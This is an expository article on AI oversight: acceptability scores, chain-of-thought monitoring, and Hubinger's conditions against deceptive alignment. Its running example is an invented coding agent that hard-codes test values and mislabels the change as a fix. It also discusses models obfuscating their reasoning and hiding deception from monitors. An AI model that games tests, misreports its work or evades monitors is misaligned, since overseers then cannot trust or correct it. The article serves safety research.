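# Language models as overseers: acceptability scores and amplified copies of the overseen model

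## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and acting on the results. For language models, people have done much of the checking. They judge a model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to correct the model. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones and there are enough people to read what the model produces. Otherwise, a developer can give the job to a second language model, the overseer. It reads the work of the first model, the overseen model, and returns an acceptability score, a number for how likely the work is to be free of things the model must never do, such as deliberately deceiving the people it works for. The overseer may be a separate model trained for the purpose, or a copy of the overseen model made stronger with more computation, more copies, better tools or human help.

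A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training that adjusts those weights towards a particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer fine-tunes the model to produce more of what they rated highly. This requires more ratings than people can easily supply, so developers usually use the ratings they have to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output and gives that prediction as a number. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

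*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, even after they reach broadly human-level performance. This supervision must work even when a model knows important things its supervisors don't, or is trying to mislead them. Plain RLHF does not ensure reliable supervision in either case, because the quality of its ratings is limited by the raters' judgment.

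A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In 2022, users mostly got one by asking for it, for instance by adding "let's think step by step" to a question, and they found that this often improved the answers, especially in mathematics. An overseer can read the chain of thought as well as the answer, which is much of what makes the scheme interesting.

### A coding agent and its overseer

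In an invented example, a firm asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a payroll program that fails three automatic tests. The agent tries two fixes, and neither works. It then writes in its reasoning that the tests check only three salaries, that a function returning the three expected figures would pass, and that a reviewer probably won't look inside the function. It submits such a function with the description "fixed rounding error".

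The overseer receives the firm's request, the agent's reasoning and the change, and returns 0.12, its estimate of the probability that the material is acceptable. If the overseer is well calibrated, about twelve of every hundred cases it scores at 0.12 will prove acceptable on close inspection.

The score has no effect until someone decides how to use it. The firm might require a score of at least 0.9 for a change to go through without human review. Its software would then hold back this change, which scored 0.12, and alert a programmer, who would find the three figures and reject the change. The agent's developer can also use the score in training. A score of 0.12 then acts as a low reward, and training adjusts the agent's weights to make this kind of reasoning less likely the next time a repair proves difficult.

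Suppose instead that the agent had misread the rounding rule and submitted wrong code in good faith. The program would still be broken, but the score should be high, because "acceptable", in the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's sense, allows for honest mistakes. An ordinary reward model, trained on programmers' ratings of finished work, predicts how highly they would rate the result. It might score the fake repair higher than the honest failure, because the fake repair passes its tests.

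The overseer is a function *O* that takes the request *x*, the chain of thought *c* and the change *y*, and returns a score *s* = *O*(*x*, *c*, *y*). Filtering means choosing a threshold *t* and letting *y* through only if *s* ≥ *t*. Training on the score means adjusting the agent to raise the average of *s* over many requests.

### Lanham's research direction

Tamera Lanham, a machine learning engineer who had moved into AI safety, published *Externalized reasoning oversight* on 3 August 2022. She uses "externalized reasoning" to mean that a language model reads a question, writes out a series of steps and only then gives its answer. Step-by-step methods had just produced leading results on several reasoning benchmarks, including 50.3 per cent accuracy on MATH, a collection of mathematical problems. Developers therefore had their own reasons to make models write out their reasoning, and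 a safety method could use text that the models would write anyway.

Lanham doubted that approving outputs would be enough. A model trained with RLHF looks better behaved, but the ratings don't show what goal, if any, it has acquired, and it could behave well during training and differently after release. She hoped people could approve or disapprove of the reasoning itself. If the reasoning actually produces the answer, a plan to deceive has to appear in it.

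This makes the proposal a form of process oversight. CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a section of an AI safety textbook, contrasts this with outcome oversight. In mathematics, for example, a process overseer marks every step of a solution rather than just the final answer. Marking each step gives more precise feedback and leaves less room for a model to earn a high mark by an unintended method. It is also harder for the overseer. CeSIA gives the example of chip design, where anyone can score a finished layout by its area and power consumption, but only an expert can say whether each decision along the way was sound.

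According to Lanham, the scheme requires tests that can establish whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, models whose reasoning passes those tests, and a way to oversee that reasoning once people can trust it.

She acknowledged that she had defined authenticity only vaguely. She wanted the word to cover whatever people would need in order to trust that disapproved reasoning couldn't go undetected. CeSIA breaks this into three properties. The reasoning must actually cause the conclusion rather than justify it afterward. It must also be complete, with no critical step left out, and straightforward, with no hidden messages in the wording. The payroll agent could fail on any of these. For example, it could decide on the fake repair internally and then write a plausible paragraph about rounding, or it could leave out the sentence about the reviewer.

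Experimenters can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it, which they can't do with human thought. They can delete a step or plant an error and see whether the answer changes. Lanham had sketched some tests like these and kept them behind a small puzzle, so that web crawlers wouldn't carry them into a future model's training data. She thought them far from foolproof, even taken together. A more basic worry is that a test that could settle authenticity in every case would amount to knowing whether a network's text matches its internal computation. That is close to the whole problem of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, so the proposal may have moved the hard part without making it any smaller. I think editing the text is a partial answer at best. It can expose reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, but it has more trouble with reasoning that contributes to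 the answer while hiding what else produced it.

Lanham offered two ideas for building authentic reasoners, both as illustrations. One is to use a network with fewer layers. A network passes each piece of text through its layers in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it must write something down. With fewer layers, a model depends more on its written reasoning. According to the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can't complete a sufficiently complicated computation internally and have to put part of it into the chain of thought. The other idea is to train a second network, an adversary, to guess the answer from the model's internal states partway through its reasoning. Training the model to make the adversary fail should stop it from settling the answer early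 and make it rely on its remaining steps.

Ought, a research organisation, was pursuing a stricter version at the time. Its researchers split a task into small pieces of reasoning that don't share the wider context, so later steps can use only what earlier steps pass to them. This structure enforces completeness but makes the method somewhat less convenient.

Any of these models must also perform about as well as ordinary ones, or developers won't use them. Critics of the approach point to a legibility penalty. Many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to explain everything may perform worse than one that doesn't. The penalty should be smallest in fields where people already write their reasoning down, such as mathematics and programming, so it is probably less of a concern for the payroll case than for controlling a fusion reactor.

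For the last condition, the oversight itself, Lanham named two ways to use a judgement of the model's reasoning. First, automated tools could scan a deployed model's reasoning for signs of deception, long-range scheming or goals such as gaining power, before anyone acts on its output. If the tools found any, they would block the action and raise an alarm. She thought such tools could be simpler than the model they oversee. The second use is fine-tuning with RLHF, in which people approve or disapprove of the reasoning process and training makes the approved kind more common. She warned that training against a detector may teach the model to obfuscate its reasoning. The payroll agent, for example, might learn to leave the reviewer out of its reasoning while still faking repairs.

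### What the proposal leaves out

The proposal does not cover some dangers. CeSIA relays an objection from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who compares AI systems with humans driving other species to extinction, mostly not on purpose but by building, farming or polluting without giving the species any thought. A model could do great harm as a side effect of a large project without a single objectionable line in its reasoning, and the overseer would have to foresee the harm on its own. If the payroll agent had renamed a database column and so broken the neighboring pension program, its chain of thought would have looked innocent. Lanham accepted that such failures would remain. She was targeting reasoning that people would disapprove of if they saw it, and she left open whether the transparency might help with other dangers. One could add models to look for side effects, but someone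 would have to know which effects to ask about.

The proposal also gives little detail about the overseer. Lanham called it "still just a sketch with many details left to be filled in", and her account of the filtering tools does not specify what data to train them on, what threshold should raise the alarm or how to decide whether an alarm was justified. Automated tools do the filtering, while people give the approval that drives the fine-tuning.

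Very large models put that second arrangement under strain. One possible reason for failure that Lanham listed is that the oversight condition may be impossible to achieve. If people can't follow a model's reasoning, their approval of it is weak evidence that it is sound, and training on that approval could reward reasoning that merely looks sound. A developer might then train a separate model to supply the acceptability score, or use amplification, which makes a stronger overseer out of the overseen model, for example by letting a person consult many copies of it. Both routes need steps that the sketch doesn't contain. Someone has to correctly label the examples that the separate model learns from, or explain why an amplified copy would report honestly on a model with the same weights.

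This work was small in the summer of 2022. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, described it as targeting deception and put its scale at roughly one person's summer project, though they noted that others were also working on the approach. Parts of it have since become ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers of protection for agents, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

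### Three separate choices

The coding example combines three decisions that a developer can make independently. In the notation above, they are what to put in the brackets, what to do with *s*, and what to use as *O*.

The firm showed its overseer the chain of thought *c* along with the change *y*. It could instead have shown the change alone, the change with a log of the commands the agent ran, or the change with measurements of the network's internal activity. A persuasive but false explanation might raise the score of a bad change, so more material isn't always better. Still, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

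Using the score as a filter leaves the agent unchanged, so a developer who finds that the overseer is unreliable can quickly replace that overseer. Training on the score changes the agent, and the overseer's errors become part of what the agent learns. If the score depends on *c*, training also pushes the agent to write a *c* that scores well, which could alter the text that made the fake repair visible.

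The judge, *O*, can be a programmer, a model that a developer trained for the job, an amplified copy of the agent, or some combination of these. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue for combinations because people and AI systems have complementary strengths and weaknesses, so together they should in principle give a stronger signal than either alone. A programmer with an hour to spare would have caught the three hard-coded salaries unaided. The case for using a model to replace or assist the programmer depends on how often programmers lack that hour or would need longer.

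## Why people may be unable to oversee very large models alone

Human overseers can fall short in several ways, and a programmer with too little time is only the simplest case. A model may produce more than people can read (volume) or do work that goes beyond what they know (expertise). Its training may have taught it to win their approval whether or not its work deserves it (persuasion). Its output may also not reveal how the network produced it (opacity). These limits have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

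### More work than people can read

Software companies have good records of how much code people write and check, because their tools log both. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are merged into the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. Actual output per active developer rose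 further, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

The review figures are raw counts and don't separate causes. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers had reached a limit on how much code they could read carefully, although they may have read some of the code they approved without comment.

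The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss most of the problems an acceptability score is meant to catch, such as a payroll function with three hard-coded salaries, which would not be reverted until somebody noticed it. The company was also an unusually favourable site, with no cap on AI spending and many new code repositories, so other firms may see a smaller increase in code.

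There is less evidence outside software. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle, and expects AI to end up reviewing what AI writes. This is a position paper and gives no counts, but the mechanism is the same as in software, with AI producing work faster than people can review it.

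### Work beyond the checker's knowledge

More time doesn't help a checker who can't follow the work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and their solutions, from specialists. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. The researchers gave the problems to AI agents that could search the web and run code, and graded the final answers automatically. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right.

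The model's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions only after looking again and consulting the specialists. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's.

So even an answer key written by the best-qualified people had marked correct work as wrong. A developer who had used that key as a training reward would have penalised the model for being right. The errors were found only because the model disagreed with the key. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, nothing would have prompted anyone to check. Chandra and colleagues also doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection, so overseeing one model across all of it would take a panel.

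Still, people settled these disputes. The specialists knew enough to find their own errors once they knew where to look, though not always enough to get the answer right unprompted. They were therefore more capable than you would think from the headline score, though people may not always be able to do this.

The errors that remain get harder to see as models improve. In the physics tests, two weaker agents used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem, an error a specialist would spot quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, made an error on one problem by taking its starting data from a relevant paper when the question had specified different data. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same tendency when language models do the checking. Across 12 benchmarks, they caught the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. A very capable model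 would make fewer mistakes, but its overseer would be more likely to miss them.

### Output trained to win approval

RLHF pushes a model towards answers that people approve of, even when those answers are false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how strong this effect is with real people as judges.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, for a reading task, and 10 students who knew Python for a programming task. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and could see the model's choice and its argument. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

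The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made people accept more of their mistakes. When the researchers trained the reading model with a reward model built from judgements of the same kind of task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. When they used a reward model built from the general preferences of chatbot users, the share rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. For the programming model, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people thought to try, much like the payroll agent's function.

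Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made the training behind these numbers unrealistic and easy to exploit. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text and switched to a newer model that could process it, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and accuracy no longer suffered as the reward rose. They did this for one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

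The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces models like these, but not the finding that these particular models misled people. A narrower claim also still holds, that training for approval trains a model to persuade if the judge can't check the facts and the model can't gain by being right. With very large models, the first condition is likely because people lack the expertise to check. The second is less likely because a capable model can often earn approval by being correct.

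Later studies support the general worry with different evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants. It found that further training could make models up to 51 per cent more persuasive on political issues, and that the methods that raised persuasiveness also lowered factual accuracy. Some of the models were trained explicitly to persuade, so this shows more about what is possible than about what happens by accident. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) is closer to the accidental case and reports that RLHF made two small Llama models more indifferent to the truth.

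In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how well each version stayed accurate when a simulated user pushed back. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most flattering version. People who then used the four versions to discuss policy or improve their emails rated the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A developer who trained on those ratings would push the model away from its most accurate version.

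People may not learn to distrust a model that is consistently wrong unless they find out the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using a language model told to argue for a given answer to questions about physics, probability and logic. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the model's record made no reliable difference. The participants were not trained overseers and the model was told to persuade, so these rates may not apply to professional review. The dependence on feedback probably does, because an overseer often has to decide before anyone knows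 the right answer.

### No readable plan in the network

The reading model in Wen's experiment had about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Reading them at one per second would take a person more than 220 years and reveal almost nothing, because no one can tell from a single weight what the model is trying to do. People therefore judge a model mostly by its output and infer the rest.

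This matters especially for acceptability, because an honest mistake and a deliberate deception can look identical. After one of their experiments, Jones and colleagues asked participants why their adviser had been wrong. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the always-wrong model gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made errors and 5.9 to the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to mislead them. They had noticed that the adviser was unreliable but could not tell whether it was mistaken or deceiving them.

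Measurements of the network's internal activity might settle such cases, but results so far are mixed. A probe is a small classifier that uses this activity to predict some property of the output. Earlier researchers had built a probe to separate good from bad programs in a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears. The probe scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. The probe may have missed a deception that was there, or there may have been nothing to find because the model had no internal record that its programs were wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

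Opacity also limits what people can learn about a model before something goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor has to predict how the model will behave in situations that haven't arisen, and even a large amount of past output is weak evidence of that if the model can tell a test from real use. A written chain of thought helps if it reflects the reasoning that produced the output.

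### Is judging easier than producing?

Many researchers think the case against human oversight is weaker than these limits suggest, because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if an AI assistant helps a person evaluate a model's work, the assistant's job is also easier than the model's, so its help should in turn be easier to evaluate, and so on. Leike applies the argument to alignment research, where people could judge AI systems' work even if they couldn't have done it themselves.

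Computer-checked proofs are the best case for human oversight of very large models. AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and some of these proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean. A program can then check every step against fixed rules. Fatigue and rhetoric don't affect the result, and the check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but this is usually much less work than following the argument.

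Formal proofs are a special case, though, because mathematicians designed them to be checkable. Most work isn't designed that way. Suppose a firm asks a model for a thirty-year investment plan for its pension fund, and the plan contains a flaw that will leave the fund short in year fifteen. The overseer can't test the plan by running it. To approve it, someone has to forecast markets, wages and lifespans, which is most of the work of writing a plan. Checking may even be harder than writing, because a writer can keep to investments they understand, while a checker has to evaluate whatever the writer chose.

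Delay also makes it harder for people to learn from feedback. In a marketplace study, *RLHS* (2025) reports that users' satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell sharply once they learned the outcomes. As a remedy, it tests simulating the consequences before asking for a rating. This seems workable for purchases but much less so for long-term decisions such as pensions.

It is also easier to confirm a flaw than to rule out flaws. If someone points to the line in the plan that assumes 9 per cent growth forever, a trustee can see that it is wrong, but to certify that the plan has no such line, the trustee has to check all of it. A second model that points out possible flaws could therefore help a person who would never have found them alone.

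Even where judging work is easier than producing it, people may not be able to keep up with a model. Suppose checking takes a fraction *a* of the time a person would need to produce the work, and a model produces *N* hours' worth of human work every hour. Keeping up then takes *aN* people. If checking is ten times faster than producing (*a* = 0.1) and the model does the work of fifty people (*N* = 50), that one model needs five full-time checkers, and more each time it speeds up.

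The size of the advantage also varies. *Variation in Verification* found that a language model's skill at checking generally rises with its skill at solving problems, so a checker much weaker than the overseen model may have little advantage left. Training can also shrink the advantage. Leike describes an experiment on school mathematics in which people had 45 seconds to judge a solution. As a model was trained only to get correct answers, people got worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. Training it alongside a small model that had to check its work made people better at this, but the model solved fewer problems.

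### What kind of overseer each limit calls for

If the only problem is the volume of work, the checker needs to be faster than people but not more capable. Any engineer at He's company could have reviewed any one of the pull requests properly, so a model that matched the engineers at a fraction of the cost would solve the problem. The revert rates can't show whether the company's automated reviewers did match them.

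Speed alone would not help with the physics problems. A fast overseer with the same gaps in knowledge as the specialists would have marked the same correct answers wrong. Checking these problems requires an overseer that knows more, such as a model specialised in the field or an amplified copy of the overseen model, which at least starts with the same knowledge as the model it checks. The specialists are still worth keeping, because they could settle a disagreement once they were shown it.

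It is less clear whether a model overseer would solve the problem of persuasion. In Wen's reading task, the correct answers came from people with no time limit, so a checker quick enough to read the whole passage would have removed much of the model's advantage. But an overseer trained on the approval of hurried people would probably inherit their weaknesses. It needs its own access to the facts, and its training labels need to come from people who had time to check them.

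Only opacity requires the overseer to look inside the model. A fast and expert overseer that read only the payroll function would flag the three hard-coded figures. But it couldn't tell whether the agent meant to fool the reviewer or had mistaken the three test cases for the whole specification, and the acceptability score depends on which it was.

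## What counts as acceptable

Developers need to decide what must never happen before an acceptability score is useful. Christiano wanted a standard that a model could meet every time, including on inputs nobody had tried. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes his two conditions for such a standard. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it. Second, requiring the model always to behave acceptably shouldn't make a hard problem much harder.

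The first of these conditions favours a broad definition of "unacceptable", because developers will have to tolerate anything the definition omits, but the second favours a narrow one, because the model has to avoid everything it covers on every input. For some tasks there may be no definition that satisfies both. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* expresses the hope that developers can stay competitive while using advanced machine learning only where it is clear what counts as acceptable.

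Christiano gives the example of a self-driving car. Crashing is tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering up the crash is unacceptable. A mediocre driver can promise never to hide a crash, though even a very good one can't promise never to have one. Doing nothing useful is also acceptable, so a car that never leaves the garage passes, and the reward has to provide the incentive to drive.

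### Why "never" differs from a quality grade

A quality grade is an average, so good work can make up for bad. Christiano's standard separates the probability that a system ever fails catastrophically from the reward it earns if it doesn't, and no amount of reward offsets a failure. Suppose the payroll agent earns 1 for each honest repair and 0 for each faked one, and fakes one repair in a thousand. It fails Christiano's standard despite averaging 0.999.

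Testing also supports the two standards very differently. A few thousand trials give a good estimate of an average, but they say little about "never". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works through a simple case. A model behaves acceptably on all *m* training tasks and then faces *n* tasks in use, each independent and of the same kind. Let *p* be its unknown chance of behaving acceptably on any one task, and treat all values of *p* as equally likely at the start. After *m* successes, the probability density of *p* is (*m* + 1)*p*^*m*. Averaging *p*^*n* over that density gives (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1) as the chance that all *n* tasks go well, so the chance of at least one unacceptable act is

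*n*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

If a model completes a million tests without an unacceptable act, the chance of at least one in its next 10,000 tasks is about 1 per cent. Over the next million tasks, the chance is about 50 per cent. To keep the risk low, a developer would have to test the model far more than customers use it. The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish tests from real use. For example, a model that misbehaves only after a certain date would pass every test run before that date.

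### Actions, reasoning and whole models

An overseer can apply the standard to one action, to the chain of thought behind it, or to the model as a whole.

For actions, Christiano starts from catastrophes, events so bad that people won't let them happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He adds that a record of events should count as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that people could fairly expect it to handle. One reader pointed out that if judgments were based only on outcomes, no system could pass, because some environment would always produce the disaster whatever the system did. The judge therefore has to assess something closer to whether the action was *knowably* going to cause harm.

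Lanham wanted automated tools to scan the agent's chain of thought, which may show what the agent knew and intended. But an objectionable idea in the text doesn't by itself make the reasoning unacceptable. If the payroll agent writes that hard-coding three salaries would pass the tests, adds that this would cheat the firm, and then finds the real bug, it has reasoned well. The overseer has to judge which ideas the agent acted on, and a search for phrases like "reviewer won't look" can't do that.

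A judgement about the whole model covers what it would do on every input, including those it has never received. Christiano illustrates the difficulty with aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems, removing everyone who refuses. After a few generations, the humans appear in behavioural tests to always solve whatever problem they get. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape. In that case, the humans would be an unacceptable "model" even though all their actions so far had been acceptable.

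The AI version of this is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects that doing so will protect goals its trainers would reject. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave the most exact definition of an acceptable model in his research agenda on preventing deceptive alignment, written around 2020.

### Hubinger's three predicates

A predicate is a test that returns true or false. Hubinger defines three of them on the space of all possible models *M*:

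- *S*(*M*): the model is not catastrophic. It really does avoid the thing people fear, for example deceptive alignment.
- *A*(*M*): the model is acceptable. It meets some condition that the developer has chosen because it should guarantee *S*.
- *O_A*(*M*): the overseer thinks that the model is acceptable.

*S* is a weak kind of safety. A useless model can satisfy it, so ordinary training is still needed to make the model do what people want. The overseer might be an amplified copy of the model or engineers with interpretability tools. In practice, the overseer would likely return a probability that *A*(*M*) is true, which makes *O_A* an acceptability score with a threshold applied.

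The basic acceptability condition is that an acceptable model isn't catastrophic, or *A*(*M*) → *S*(*M*) for every model *M*. This condition concerns only the choice of *A*, and could hold even if nobody could check *A* in practice.

The basic oversight condition is *S*(*M*) ∧ *O_A*(*M*) → *A*(*M*), meaning that if a model isn't catastrophic and the overseer thinks it acceptable, then it is acceptable. The condition doesn't require the overseer to judge catastrophic models correctly. Hubinger deliberately left out that requirement because he didn't want the scheme to depend on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool.

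Three true-or-false tests give eight combinations. The first condition removes the two in which a model is acceptable but catastrophic, and the second removes the one in which the overseer passes a safe but unacceptable model. Five regions remain:

| Region | *S* | *A* | *O_A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | true | true | true |
| Overseer-disallowed | true | true | false |
| Acceptability-disallowed | true | false | false |
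| Detectable catastrophic | false | false | false |
| Undetectable catastrophic | false | false | true |

Training should end in the effective region. The two "disallowed" regions form a buffer zone of safe models that the overseer rejects. The two catastrophic regions are the danger zone.

Training moves a model through this space by small adjustments to its weights. Each adjustment follows the gradient, the direction that most improves the training score. Hubinger's buffer condition is that no single step can take a model from the effective region to the danger zone. His oversight gradient condition is that inside the buffer zone the gradient always points away from the danger zone. If both conditions hold, a model that starts outside the danger zone can never enter it.

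### One training run

Suppose a developer trains the payroll agent and takes myopia as the predicate *A*, meaning that the model doesn't choose its outputs for their later consequences. The overseer inspects the network after every step. At step 5,000 the agent is in the effective region and simply works on the current repair. Step 5,001 makes it favour repairs that might lead its developers to keep using it. It hasn't deceived anyone, so *S* still holds, but it is no longer myopic. As intended, the overseer notices, training penalises the change, and the agent is myopic again by step 5,010.

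If the basic acceptability condition fails, some myopic models are catastrophic. The agent could then become one of them while remaining myopic, and an overseer that correctly reported its myopia would not flag a problem.

If the basic oversight condition fails, the overseer passes the agent at step 5,001, when the agent is safe but no longer myopic. The overseer may have been checking whether the agent finishes its repairs instead of whether it is myopic. The agent receives no penalty and can keep drifting towards deception.

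The buffer condition can fail in two ways. In one, step 5,001 takes the agent straight into the undetectable region, and the overseer approves of the agent throughout. Hubinger describes a particularly bad version, in which the agent deceives clumsily early in training and the overseer catches it each time, so there seems to be a comfortable margin. Later the agent is competent enough to hide its deception as soon as it starts, so there is no longer any margin.

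In the other run, the agent enters the region of detectable deception at step 5,001. The overseer flags the deception, the penalty applies, and the score recovers by step 5,010. To the developer, this looks exactly like the successful run, but the agent has learned to deceive better. Hubinger therefore counts detectable deception as part of the danger zone, even if developers can handle it early on.

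The oversight gradient condition fails if the agent enters the buffer at step 5,001 and the overseer objects, but the next adjustments still move the agent into the danger zone.

The agent might also have been deceptive at step 0. Hubinger thought this unlikely for a network with random weights, since deceiving its trainers requires some understanding of training. He was less sure about fine-tuning a model that already knows a lot, which is how a developer would build a payroll agent.

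The buffer condition seems hardest to guarantee. A tiny change in weights can sometimes greatly change behaviour, and the condition has to exclude such jumps. An overseer also can't realistically inspect a large network after every training step. If it inspects every hundredth step, the buffer has to be at least a hundred steps wide. Hubinger noted evidence that very large models need relatively few steps to learn.

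The other two of his six conditions concern competitiveness. Performance competitiveness requires that the best model in the effective region be not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model anywhere. This limits the width of the buffer, because a wider buffer excludes more safe and possibly excellent models. It also limits how specific *A* can be. If *A* specified exactly how a model must work, developers could never train a model more capable than those they knew how to specify. Training competitiveness requires that adding the overseer's verdict to the training objective not slow training much, so the findings *A* needs from interpretability tools should be as few and as simple as possible.

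### Why check myopia and not deception

Hubinger calls this approach precursor checking. The overseer looks for a property that a model would lose before becoming deceptive, so that training can correct the model while it is still honest. In deceptive alignment, a model gives up something now to get its way after release. A model has no reason to do this if it doesn't choose its outputs for their later consequences.

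His practical reasons for not looking for deception itself are strong. A check that finds no deception now doesn't rule it out later. Once a model is deceptive, it is trying to hide this from the overseer and may get better at doing so. Training a deceptive model to look honest to the overseer may also just teach it to hide its deception better, a risk that experiments on obfuscation examine.

He also cites Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. This is a weaker reason, because the theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular program, and it would count equally against checking myopia if myopia were defined by behaviour. It does support using predicates about a network's internal mechanism, which developers can shape during training to make it easier to inspect.

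Myopia is also a flawed predicate, because it removes the motive for deceptive alignment but not for every lie. The payroll agent may have hard-coded three salaries only to get that one change approved, and a perfectly myopic agent could do the same. If *S* means "not deceptively aligned", that agent might satisfy both *S* and *A*. A developer who also wants to prevent the fake repair needs a second standard for individual actions.

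Requiring myopia may also limit performance. A myopic model can still think about the future. It could write a good thirty-year pension plan if it were trying only to produce a good plan, not to influence what happened afterwards. It is harder to see how a myopic agent would run the fund for thirty years. One critic of the proposal suggested checking instead that a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. This directly targets the gain in power that makes later defection worthwhile, and the critic expected it to reduce capability less.

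Hubinger stopped work on the agenda before finishing it, and his views have since shifted, so the six conditions are better read as a specification than as his current plan. In the later *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he still describes overseeing systems smarter than their overseers as one of the main reasons alignment might be hard, while overseeing less capable systems should be fairly easy. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he agrees with Leike that this is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how current systems will fare against it.

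### How clear is the line?

The case for an acceptability standard depends heavily on unacceptable behaviour being easy to recognise. Christiano gives the example of a chess-playing AI that murders its opponent, which is clearly unacceptable and doesn't become harder to recognise as such when the AI gets better at chess. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* similarly assumes that developers can train a model to distinguish clearly between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

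Chess is a favourable example because murder has nothing to do with playing well. In other jobs, doing the work involves judging what is acceptable. An agent that negotiates contracts has to decide what to reveal and what to withhold. A better negotiator will find more ways to create a false impression without stating anything false, so understanding what is acceptable does get harder as skill increases.

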